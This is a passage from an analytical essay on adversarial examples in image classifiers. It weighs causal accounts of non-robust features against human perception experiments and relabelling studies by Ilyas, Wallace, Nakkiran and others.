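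$$P(\text{pale}\mid \text{brightness }1,\ \text{dim})=1,\qquad P(\text{pale}\mid\text{dim})=0.5 .$$

In Zhang and colleagues' diagram, style helps to predict the label only in combination with an image that also carries content. If the diagram is right, a network that kept only the style would do no better than guessing. Yet they say that networks can perform well by fitting the association between label and style "even though the genuine content information is dropped".

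They cite an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in support, but its results fit the diagram badly. Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled the picture with that class. The new labels looked wrong to people. Yet a new network trained on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and about 10% for guessing among ten classes.

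Some of this success could have come from traces of robust features in the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which they used a fixed rule to convert each old label to a new one, so that features such as a dog's visible shape were consistently paired with the wrong class. The new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

The patterns in these perturbations evidently predict labels in ordinary photographs without the features people see. In the diagram, any pattern that predicts labels this way must carry information about content, so it cannot be pure style. The same is true of the invented cat-and-dog texture, because the animal produces both the texture and the shape. A diagram for such a texture would need an arrow from content to texture, or a common cause of the two. Zhang and colleagues rule out both by assuming that style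 is independent of content.

### A human phenomenon or a model phenomenon?

Zhang and colleagues end their causal analysis by suggesting that adversarial examples are "a model phenomenon rather than merely a human phenomenon". They were responding to Ilyas and colleagues, who called adversarial examples fundamentally human because people choose which images count as similar.

The two descriptions are compatible. An adversarial example requires both a network that changes its answer and a standard by which the new answer is wrong. Suppose an attacker gives a cat picture a dog's texture, and a network that follows texture answers "dog". The picture is no longer an adversarial example if we replace the network with one that reads only shape, because that network answers "cat". It is also not an adversarial example if we keep the original network but ask which animal's texture the picture has,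 because "dog" is then correct.

The training data matter as well. Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. They then trained a new network on it in the ordinary way, without attacks, and it had good accuracy on both ordinary and attacked test images. So ordinary training can produce a fairly robust network if the pictures contain few useful non-robust features.

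Researchers still disagree about whether a fooled network has made a mistake by any standard other than a human one. Ilyas and colleagues think a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". Zhang and colleagues think the network has gone wrong by relying on spurious correlations. But they called the altered factors spurious because altering them didn't change people's decisions. Their argument therefore assumes the human standard, so it can't show that the network is wrong by any other.

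Someone who wanted a standard independent of human perception could use the object's actual class, or some other measurement of the object, as the target. Whether the network had made an error would then depend on facts about the object, not on whether anyone had noticed the perturbation.

### Defining the features without an attack

Tang and colleagues accuse Ilyas and colleagues of circularity, and they are partly right, since non-robust features are by definition ones that attackers can flip. But the definition doesn't guarantee that any *useful* non-robust features exist, or that attacks on real networks exploit them. If attacks had exploited only blind spots that predict nothing, the network trained on relabelled pictures should have done little better than guessing. The definition still doesn't explain why people make no use of these features, if indeed they don't.

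Tang and colleagues' own definition treats non-robust features as confounding effects, measured by the gap between $P(Y\mid X=x)$ and $P(Y\mid do(X=x))$. The size of this gap depends on what $Y$ is, and their paper is not consistent about it. In their diagram, $Y$ is the network's prediction. A network computes its prediction from the pixels alone, so the prediction is the same whether someone finds image $x$ or supplies it, and the gap is zero. Elsewhere they write about patterns that occur together with certain labels. If $Y$ is the label from an annotator who saw only the picture, the gap is again zero. The definition therefore misses a screened-off texture, which is the kind of feature it was supposed to capture.

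Tang and colleagues also built a toy dataset of geometric shapes and coloured blocks, in which they made the shapes causal and the colours only correlated with the classes. A network trained in the ordinary way learned to use the colours, and attacks on it mostly altered the coloured blocks. This shows that attackers can exploit a feature that is non-causal by design. Researchers don't design the features in a collection of photographs, so they have to find out which ones are causal.

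Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, assume that the class of a handwritten digit causes its image, together with two other groups of causes: those that nobody can set artificially, which include writing style, and those that someone can manipulate, such as the digit's rotation or position. They define a perturbation as a valid attack if it intervenes only on the manipulable causes and leaves the class and the writing style unchanged. This definition doesn't mention a network's errors or people's decisions. In their diagram, the image is an effect of the class, so no feature of the image causes the class. Calling a feature "non-causal" here can only mean that something other than the class produced it.

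This definition avoids the circle, but taken literally it has an odd consequence. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down changes its rotation but not the digit the writer wrote, so the perturbation is valid and the correct answer is still 6, although almost everyone will read a 9. By this definition, the rotation is a successful attack on human readers. If the target is instead the label that people would give, the correct answer becomes 9 and those readers are right.

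### Are people immune by definition?

Two papers attribute human robustness to causal reasoning. According to *CausalAdv*, people are immune to adversarial attacks because "humans are more sensitive to causal relations than statistical associations". Zhang, Zhang and Li give the example of a child who has learned what an elephant is and can then recognise one in a photograph, whatever the lighting or location.

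Part of this immunity follows from the definition of an adversarial example. Let $h$ be the human labelling function, and let $h(x')$ be the correct label for an altered image $x'$. A classifier $f$ makes an error when

$$f(x')\ne h(x').$$

If people replace the classifier, $f$ is $h$, and the condition becomes $h(x')\ne h(x')$, which is impossible. If an alteration made everyone say "dog" about a photograph of a cat, researchers would either change the correct label to "dog" or decide that the alteration was too large to count. They would not record a failure of human vision in either case.

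An individual can disagree with the majority. It is also an empirical question whether people's answers stay the same, $h(x')=h(x)$, for every change within a given pixel budget. Showing people the pictures that fooled a network tests this only weakly, because the attacker searched for changes that would affect the network. A fairer test would search just as hard for small changes that affect people.

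Even if people passed that test, they might have done so without causal reasoning. An annotator who associates certain shapes with the word "cat" will ignore a misleading texture without knowing that the animal produced both. She may ignore it because she reads shapes so reliably that the texture would add almost nothing, or because it is too fine for her to see.

Tang and colleagues suggest a mechanism that does not require the viewer to reason. The retina samples an image much more densely at the centre of gaze than at the edges. They conjecture that, as the centre of gaze changes, the overall structure of an object registers consistently but small local patterns do not. They describe this as a causal intervention, which the anatomy of the eye would carry out.

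Several kinds of evidence would give the claim about causal reasoning some content:

- Researchers could use a correct answer that does not come from anyone's judgment of the picture. They could photograph animals whose species they know from genetic tests, alter the photographs, and measure whether people identify fewer of them correctly.
- They could teach people unfamiliar categories with two equally visible and equally predictive features. One group would only observe examples. The other would also change the features and discover that just one of them affects the category. If causal knowledge protects people, the second group should be much harder to mislead with the other feature.
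- They could vary how people look. A picture that appears for a tenth of a second leaves little time for deliberate reasoning or for moving the eyes, so if people resist attacks equally well under those conditions, neither explanation looks promising. If they do worse, a longer look with the gaze fixed on one point would help to separate the two, because it restores the time to reason but not the eye movements.

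## Does human vision ignore the features that fool networks?

When a person still calls a picture "cat" after an adversarial attack, we can't tell from her answer alone whether her vision uses the added pattern. Her eyes may be unable to resolve the pattern, she may see it but not treat it as evidence about cats, or the rest of the picture may outweigh it.

More sensitive experiments exist, but they measure different things. Some test whether people can detect a perturbation, that is, tell the altered picture from the original. Others test whether it shifts people's forced choices slightly towards the attacker's class, or whether it changes the label they give under normal viewing. People can detect a perturbation that doesn't affect their choices, and a perturbation can shift their forced choices without changing the labels they would normally give.

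### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. People had to choose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. Each picture was followed by ten high-contrast random patterns, shown for 20 milliseconds each. This technique, called masking, is used to interrupt the brain's processing of a picture after it disappears. People then make mistakes even on ordinary photographs, so a small additional influence can measurably change their error rate.

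The researchers computed each perturbation on ten networks at once, because a pattern that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 brightness steps, four times the usual limit of 8, and people could see the changes. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, so that it was just as strong but no longer lined up with the animal or vegetable. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, whereas the unflipped ones succeeded on 57% to 89%.

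People made more mistakes with the real perturbation than with the flipped one, though not everyone did. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the real one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, present the same experiment again and put the average increase in errors at between 4 and 9 percentage points. (The two papers therefore count as one result here, not as a result and its replication.)

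To test whether perturbations cause mistakes only by degrading the picture, Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures of other things, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation of up to 40 steps towards "cat" or "dog". People had to answer "cat" or "dog", so every answer was wrong. For all three pairs of classes, they chose the class the perturbation was aimed at more than half the time. Poor picture quality can't explain this bias.

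Elsayed and colleagues conclude that these perturbations fool people who have very little time to look, but not people with unlimited time. They suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which need time to act, may protect us. They also mention the possibility that people with unlimited time are just as vulnerable to other perturbations that nobody has yet worked out how to make.

A later control experiment makes the time limit look less important. Veerabadran and colleagues gave about 50 people unlimited time to classify the cats and dogs. Participants misclassified 13.5% of pictures with the real perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. This 4.6-point gap is within the range found for brief glimpses. The researchers suspect that perturbations this strong sometimes cover up the parts of a picture that distinguish cats from dogs, and they admit that this could also explain some of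 the original effect.

### Choosing between two versions of one picture

Veerabadran and colleagues wanted to avoid both strong perturbations and brief glimpses, so they showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more cat-like. The photograph's obvious content could not favour either version because both shared it. The perturbations changed pixel values by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps.

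They ran this test in three ways, with 389 to 396 people each time:

- In one experiment, the photograph showed the class in the question, and the researchers had made one version more like that class and the other less like it, according to their networks. People might have succeeded here just by picking the sharper picture.
- In another, the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards the class in the question and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. The mirrored version looked less distorted, although a control experiment indicated that people weren't choosing on that basis.
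- In the last, one version had a perturbation towards one class and the other towards a different class, such as "cat" and "truck". People sometimes had to say which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck.

The last design is the most convincing because people's answers about the same pair of pictures changed with the question, which couldn't happen if they always picked the more distorted picture. But they had to answer odd questions, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

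Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, people chose the version the networks favoured about 54% of the time in the first experiment and 56% in the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The bias was reliable even at 2 brightness steps. At that size in the last experiment, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the perturbations.

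Suppose that someone follows the perturbation on a fraction $q$ of trials and tosses a coin on the rest. She makes the predicted choice with probability

$$q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12(1+q).$$

A rate of 52% corresponds to $q=0.04$, and 85.3% to $q\approx0.71$. By this crude measure, the perturbation influences the network almost eighteen times as often as it does people. When people classified single altered pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. Perturbations of this size therefore shift human choices but have little effect on the labels people give.

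Veerabadran and colleagues describe the theory of Ilyas and colleagues as the claim that networks exploit features that are "predictive but not causal". If "not causal" means that people don't use anything the attacker changes, the experiments with pairs of pictures count against the theory. But an attack changes many features at once, and people may respond to only some of them.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to faint traces of shape. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which analyse pictures by combining small neighbouring patches, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. Nearly 400 people chose between the two kinds and preferred those from self-attention networks, which contained more edges. Their preferences on individual pairs were weakly correlated with the difference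 in edge strength (rank correlation 0.16).

So people might be using bits of outline in the perturbation while ignoring the fine texture that causes most of the effect on the network. The researchers' method would also favour patterns that mean something to people. They used six networks together and required the pattern to keep working after random rotations and changes of size, which probably removed many of the single-network blind spots that Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs. A useful next experiment would be to remove the edges from the perturbations and test whether people are still biased.

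### How a weak influence disappears in clear pictures

The same influence can shift responses in a forced choice by two percentage points and cause no visible change in labels. Let $s$ be the strength of the evidence for "cat" over "dog" in a picture, measured in standard deviations of the random variation in a person's judgment. Suppose a perturbation towards "dog" subtracts 0.05 from $s$. The person says "cat" with probability $\Phi(s)$ before the perturbation and $\Phi(s-0.05)$ after it, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

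| Picture (invented values) | $s$ | "Cat" before | "Cat" after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally like a cat and a dog | 0 | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2.0 |
| Cat, seen in a brief glimpse | 1 | 84.1% | 82.9% | 1.2 |
| Clear photograph of a cat, no hurry | 3 | 99.865% | 99.841% | 0.024 |

The perturbation has the same weight in every row. To have an 80% chance of detecting its effect at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need roughly 10,000 answers for each version of the ambiguous picture and about 400,000 for each version of the clear photograph. If she showed altered photographs to a few hundred people and nobody changed the label, she would have learned very little about whether they use the pattern.

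The example assumes that evidence is additive. People might instead stop considering weak evidence once they are sure, in which case the effect on clear photographs would be exactly zero. No labelling experiment of a realistic size could distinguish zero from 0.024 points.

### Small changes that do change the label

The experiments so far used perturbations computed to fool ordinary networks. A fairer test would search for changes that affect people, but nobody can compute an attack on a brain directly. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used adversarially trained networks as stand-ins for the brain, because attacks on such networks tend to produce changes that look meaningful to people.

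They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds without a mask, and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. With a budget of 30 for the $\ell_2$ size of the change (pixel values from 0 to 1), about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Most viewers could be made to see a picture of a dog as a crab, a fish or a bird, depending on the perturbation.

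Two controls show that the direction of the change matters, not just its size. Perturbations of the same size generated using an ordinarily trained network had almost no effect on people. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same size limit, also had almost no effect.

How small is a change of size 30? The typical distance between two ImageNet pictures on this scale is about 130, and Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random changes of up to 30 don't disturb human recognition. But these pictures contain 150,528 pixel values, so if the change were spread evenly it would alter each one by

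$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx0.077,$$

or about 20 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. An attack that uses the full budget of 8 steps on every pixel value has an $\ell_2$ size of only about 12. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone can change people's labels within the budgets that researchers normally use to attack networks.

It shows that people's apparent immunity depends partly on which perturbations researchers have tested. It also supports the idea that networks and people respond to different features, because one kind of perturbation greatly changed what people reported while another kind of the same size hardly affected it. Adversarial training removes much of this difference but not all of it, since people typically needed about twice as large a change as an adversarially trained network did to be disrupted to the same extent.

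These people were not "fooled" under the definition of an adversarial example used so far, because the human label had changed. Elsayed and colleagues instead count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave to the *original* picture, assuming the change was too small to alter the true class. Their definition allows people to be wrong, but it depends on an assumption that is hard to defend for the pictures that Gaziv and colleagues made.

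People almost completely ignored the perturbations from the ordinary network, even though they saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. Causal reasoning and eye movements, the two earlier explanations of human robustness, therefore seem unnecessary for resisting that kind of attack. However, no mask followed the pictures, so the brain could keep processing them after they disappeared. The other perturbations had much the same effect at viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

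### Guessing what a network would answer

Other researchers ask people to predict a network's mistakes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess its answers. They ran eight experiments, most with about 200 people recruited online. Many of the pictures were *fooling images*, which look like meaningless patterns to people but which a network confidently identifies as, say, a bagel or a baseball.

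Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose between the network's label and a random one for 48 fooling images, and people picked the network's label 74% of the time. When participants saw all 48 labels at once, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. The researchers concluded that people can anticipate how networks will classify even very strange images.

The figure of 88% is easy to misread. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that a person counted as agreeing with the network if she matched it on just two of the 48 images, and that half of those who matched it once also counted. By this measure, 45% of blindfolded people would agree with the network. They recalculated the average share of images on which people and the network agreed:

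| Images | Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Network's label or a random label | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Guess the network's label, 48 options | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images | "What is this?", 48 options | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static | Match a label to one of eight images | 29.0% | 12.5% |
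| Altered handwritten digits | Guess the network's digit, nine options | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | Network's label or a random label | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface texture | Network's label or a random label | 59.6% | 50% |

Every average is above chance, but in the two tasks with 48 options, none of the 335 people agreed with the network on as many as half of the images. The experiment with altered digits is the closest to an ordinary attack, and people's agreement with the network in it was only five points above chance. By design, they also had to rule out their first impression before choosing, which excluded the label they would normally have given.

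Dujmović and colleagues then showed that people's agreement with the network depends heavily on the wrong answers they are offered. One fooling image contains a fluorescent orange curve, which the network classifies as a volcano. "Volcano" is easy to guess among random alternatives, but much harder among "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also involve a glowing curve. For ten such images, agreement was 49.8% in a group of 100 people given random alternatives and 28.5% in a group of 100 given competing ones, where chance was 25%.

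The researchers also tested 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks classified the same way. Given competing alternatives, people now agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance. Two randomly chosen networks would agree about one of these images more than 90% of the time, compared with only about 10% for a random network and a random person. For static-like images that the researchers generated themselves, people agreed with the networks at chance level, and no single image produced higher agreement than chance.

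The researchers made the test hard by hand-picking competing labels that matched the image. People still use the orange curve to rule out "bagel" and "penguin", so the test doesn't show that they get nothing from it. But the curve is not enough for them to settle on "volcano", which the network chooses with over 99% confidence.

Zhou and Firestone similarly point out that a cloud can look *like* a dog without looking as though it *is* a dog. An image classifier must choose one of its labels, so its output can't show that difference, and the people in these experiments had no way to express it either. A feature can therefore affect the answer to "which of these does it most resemble?" without affecting the answer to "what is it?".

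The two groups disagree about why people miss features that networks detect. Zhou and Firestone stress the limits of eyesight. They doubt that people could see any trace of a gibbon in a well-known panda picture that a network labels a gibbon, and they note that some perturbations are too faint to change any pixel on a display. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when an object's colour or pose visibly changes. They think networks often rely on features that "humans can see but ignore". Both explanations are probably right for different images, but only the eyesight explanation would fail if someone magnified the pattern.

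### Which details people rely on

*Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans* points out that a visual system may detect a feature without using it to recognise an object. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which early visual areas responded differently to adversarial patterns than to random noise. This result shows only that the information reaches the brain, not that people use it to recognise objects.

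One way to measure which parts of an image people use is the "bubbles" method. An experimenter covers a picture with a mask that has a few openings, moves the openings from trial to trial, and records which visible regions lead to correct answers. Experiments suggest that people rely on different parts of an object to different degrees. *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans* reports that some parts of a car contributed much more to recognition than other parts of about the same size.

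Many adversarial patterns are spread across the whole picture, so it is more informative to ask how fine a detail people use. *Spatial frequency* is a measure of fineness. A pattern of 30 light and dark stripes across a picture has a frequency of 30 cycles per image, and thinner stripes have a higher frequency. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies matter for recognising objects with a method called critical band masking. It works as follows:

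1. Turn photographs grey and reduce their contrast to 20%.
2. Add random noise that contains only a narrow band of frequencies.
3. Ask the viewer to choose among 16 classes, such as "bear" or "truck", with no time limit.
4. For each band, find the noise strength at which accuracy falls to 50%.

A viewer must depend on a band if weak noise in it is enough to ruin recognition, and doesn't need the band if even strong noise there does little harm.

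The researchers tested 14 people and 76 networks. People relied on a band only about one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency was about twice its lowest. Noise at roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image typically hurt people's accuracy most. The networks' bands were two to four times as wide and included both finer and coarser detail. Noise outside the human band could therefore lower a network's accuracy while barely affecting people's, much as an adversarial pattern does.

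This is good evidence that people and networks depend on different details, but it doesn't show that people ignore details outside their band completely. The method measures what people need to reach 50% accuracy in faint grey pictures. Someone might use fine detail as a tiebreaker in a sharp colour photograph and still get the same result in this test.

Adversarial training made the networks' bands wider, and so less like the human band. Yet Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks are the ones that carry over to people. A network can therefore become more like people in which small changes alter its answer, even as it becomes less like them in which noise it tolerates.

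The band also depends on how large the picture appears to the viewer. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, pictures spanned 14.2 degrees of the viewer's visual field. At that size, the finest stripes that a picture 224 pixels wide can contain, 112 cycles per image, would be about 8 cycles per degree, which people with normal sight can see if the contrast is high enough. If the viewer moves back until the picture spans 2 degrees, the same stripes reach 56 cycles per degree, close to the limit of the sharpest human eyesight. An annotator at her desk could therefore use a pattern that someone viewing the same screen from across the room could not.

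### Clearly visible features that people fail to learn

If people ignore a predictive texture only because they can already recognise objects by their shape, they should start using the texture when shape becomes less helpful. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) tested this by having people learn to sort artificial objects made of coloured patches into five categories. In most experiments, overall shape predicted the category, and so did another visible feature, such as the colour of one segment or the average size of the patches.

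The researchers worked out which feature people had learned by testing them on four kinds of new image. In the "conflict" images, the shape belonged to one category and the other feature to another. Here is the accuracy they would expect from each kind of learner, where the correct answer follows the shape except in the last column:

| Learner uses | Both features agree | Features conflict | Only shape | Only the other feature |
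|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | High | High | High | Low |
| The other feature | High | Low | Low | High |
| Both | High | Medium | High | High |
| Neither | Low | Low | Low | Low |

People mostly used shape and overlooked small local features, even when only 80% of the training images had an informative shape and all of them had the other feature. The main exception was the object's overall colour, which some people learned instead of shape, though few learned both. A statistical model with no prior preferences would have used all the available information. Networks readily used the other features, and relied on them more as they became more predictive, even after earlier training had taught the networks to prefer shape.

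In two further experiments, the researchers removed the informative shape or told people what kind of feature to look for, but people still failed to learn the categories from local features. So neither competition from shape nor poor eyesight can fully explain the failure, since the features were clearly visible.

These results make it more plausible that annotators would ignore a predictive texture, as they did in the invented cat-and-dog example. Subramanian and colleagues also cite an earlier measurement in which people saw pictures that combined, for example, a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, and identified them by shape 99% of the time. But Malhotra and colleagues trained people only briefly, on unfamiliar objects, whereas annotators have had years to learn what cats look like. A vet or a birdwatcher may well have learned to use small local details that a beginner would miss.

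### A matter of degree

How much human perception uses a feature depends on the task and the viewing conditions. The same perturbation can have a measurable influence when someone compares two pictures, much less when she names one clear photograph, and none when she stands too far away to see it. Existing experiments vary the task far more thoroughly than the viewing distance or the contrast, so it is unclear how quickly the influence fades as distance or contrast changes.

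A definition that relies on human use therefore has to specify the conditions. Let $v$ stand for a group of viewers, the question they answer, and the time, distance and contrast at which they look. For two images $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in the feature of interest, the size of its effect is

$$U_v(x,x')=\max_y\big|P_v(Y=y\mid man(x'))-P_v(Y=y\mid man(x))\big| .$$

$U_v$ is the largest change in the probability of any answer $y$ when one image replaces the other. We can call a feature unused under conditions $v$ if $U_v$ stays below a stated threshold for all such pairs.

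If the target is the annotated label, features should be tested under the conditions the annotators worked in, such as the yes-or-no questions that ImageNet's workers answered. Masked glimpses and comparisons between two altered omelette images are excellent ways to find out what human vision can detect, but they are poor guides to what those workers did. The perturbations of 2 brightness steps shift people's choices, so human perception uses something in them, but there is no evidence that they would change more than a tiny share of the labels in a dataset.

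## Can features that people do not use still tell the truth about an object?

A fine texture in a photograph can be good evidence about an animal even if no annotator uses it. Fur, scales and feathers reflect light differently, and a camera may record some of this difference in patterns too faint for people to notice. The object class causes these patterns, just as it causes the outlines of ears and tails, whether or not anyone looks at the picture.

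Annotated labels can hide how good such evidence is. Suppose that annotators tell two similar species of lizard apart by throat colour, which matches the species in 80% of photographs. A scale texture that nobody notices matches the species in 95%, and its mismatches have nothing to do with throat colour. Compare two networks, one that follows the throat and one that follows the texture:

| Network follows | Agrees with the annotators | Right about the species |
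|---|---|---|
| Throat colour | 100% | 80% |
| Scale texture | 77% | 95% |

Anyone who tests the networks against the annotators' labels will prefer the one that misidentifies the animals more often. If the photographs were grey, without throat colour visible, a network trained on the annotators' labels would do best by following the texture, and it would then identify the species better than the annotators did.

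Neither the throat nor the scales in a photograph cause the lizard's species, so calling the scales' texture "non-causal" gives no reason to distrust it. We should judge the texture by whether it is a real sign of the species.

### Labels that an algorithm chose

The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is the best-known evidence that networks use hidden patterns of this kind. The researchers gave each training picture a new label $t$, chosen at random or by a fixed rule based on the old label, and altered the picture so that a trained network agreed with it. To alter a picture $x$, they searched for

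$$x_{adv}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x',t),$$

the picture within the budget that gives the trained network the smallest penalty for answering $t$. New networks trained on the results could classify many ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, and they did better still on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's pictures into a few broad animal groups.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
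|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, targets from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new labels did not come from people looking at the images. In the random version, the target label was drawn at random and then determined how the algorithm changed the pixels, so the perturbation is an effect of the label, like the colour in Colored MNIST. The causal diagram for the fixed-rule version is odder, because the old label determined the new one, and the animal's visible shape had influenced the old label through the people who checked it. The features people recognise were therefore among the causes of the new label, which in turn caused the hidden patterns. The new network classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly because it relied on the hidden patterns in those photographs.

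The test photographs were ordinary, and almost all of CIFAR-10's test labels are correct, so a pattern that predicts those labels also predicts what is in the picture.

The experiment doesn't show where the patterns come from, which could be an animal's coat, the places where people photograph it, or the cameras they use. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, suggests that an attack that makes a classifier label a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Blueness is real evidence of a plane in such a collection, but it is little help in recognizing a plane in a hangar.

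### Could the new network have learned some other way?

A perturbation towards "cat" might carry a faint trace of an ordinary, visible cat feature. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces can produce a small part of the accuracy in the random version. Ilyas's team replied in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, with an example that shows how this can happen. Let a robust feature be $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and let the attacker shift it by at most 0.1. With random targets coded the same way, the feature starts out unrelated to the new label. After the attack, its average product with the new label is

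$$0+0.1=0.1 .$$

That correlation is weak, but it is in the right direction. A network that learned to use it would classify ordinary cats and dogs perfectly.

With two classes and a fixed rule that swaps them, the average product is $-1+0.1=-0.9$. The visible feature now points strongly to the wrong answer, so a network that followed it would do very badly on ordinary photographs. Engstrom and colleagues say that this problem was one of their main reasons for running the fixed-rule version. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for hidden signs than the 63.3%, although it is lower.

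Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different doubt by getting a similar result without altering any pictures. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then had it label the 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test pictures correctly.

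Wallace explains this as distillation, in which one network passes on what it has learned to another through its answers. A network's mistakes are informative because they follow the rules it has learned. If it calls a horse on grass a frog, it may be responding to green, which does help identify frogs. Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from a network's errors, and that the perturbations aren't needed.

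Engstrom and colleagues accept most of this. They say that features pass between the networks, as they had claimed all along, and that the second network could not classify new photographs well if the first had relied on features that predict nothing. This reply seems right, and another of Wallace's demonstrations helps to show why. He gave 32 random points in a square random labels, trained a small network to reproduce all 32, and trained a second network only on adversarial examples for the first. The second network gave 23 of the original points their assigned labels. Because those labels were random, it could only have recovered the first network's arbitrary boundary. On fresh points with random labels, both networks would be right about half the time. Distillation can therefore copy arbitrary labels as well as predictive features, and only a test on new cases, like the one Ilyas and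 colleagues ran, can distinguish the two.

### Attacks that contain no sign of anything

Nakkiran showed that a different attack makes the relabelling experiment fail. He trained one network as the victim and ten more from other random starting points. He then looked for an altered picture $x'$ that made

$$\mathcal{L}(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathcal{L}(f_i,x',y)$$

as small as possible. The first term rewards fooling the victim $f$ into answering $t$. The second rewards changes that leave the other ten networks' answers correct. If a pattern really is a sign of class $t$, other networks will probably have learned it too, so this search should avoid it.

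Nakkiran then changed each picture's label to the next class along and trained a new network. The last column gives this network's accuracy when that next class is counted as the correct answer. A network that had simply learned to attach the wrong names to visible shapes would give that answer.

| Attack | Also fools a newly trained network | New network's accuracy, true labels | New network's accuracy, shifted labels |
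|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $\ell_\infty$ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, $\ell_2$ | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the victim network at least 98.6% of the time, but a new network learned almost nothing from them about ordinary photographs. These perturbations resemble the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues later described. Engstrom and colleagues answer that they did not mean to claim that all adversarial examples exploit useful features. They add that the result fits their own finding that a new network learns more from perturbations that also fool more networks. In their experiment with five network designs, the original attacks most often fooled the designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures.

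Under the ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attack, the new network followed the visible shapes more often than the hidden patterns. Engstrom and colleagues report the opposite result for their own fixed-rule data. How strongly a network relies on hidden patterns therefore seems to depend on how the researchers made the perturbations.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no hidden features for a network to learn. Its images are all black or all white, with faint pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple rule based on brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer for almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. It had been robust after one pass through the data. To fit the wrong labels, it had to bend its decision boundary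 sharply around individual images, which made it fragile on other images too.

His more basic objection is to the definition of non-robust features. He points out that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same value on every image the data can contain. For example, a feature could equal "has a cat's shape" on all camera images but reverse when an image contains a certain faint speckle that no camera produces. This feature is as reliable as the shape on every real photograph, yet adding the speckle easily flips it. Its accuracy doesn't come from a second physical sign, such as something in the cat's coat. So even a useful non-robust feature need not correspond to a hidden fact about the animal.

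### What the hidden signs might be

Simple features make it easier to see what a genuine hidden sign could look like. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, considers weighted sums of pixel values, with weights $a$, and splits their usefulness under attack into two terms:

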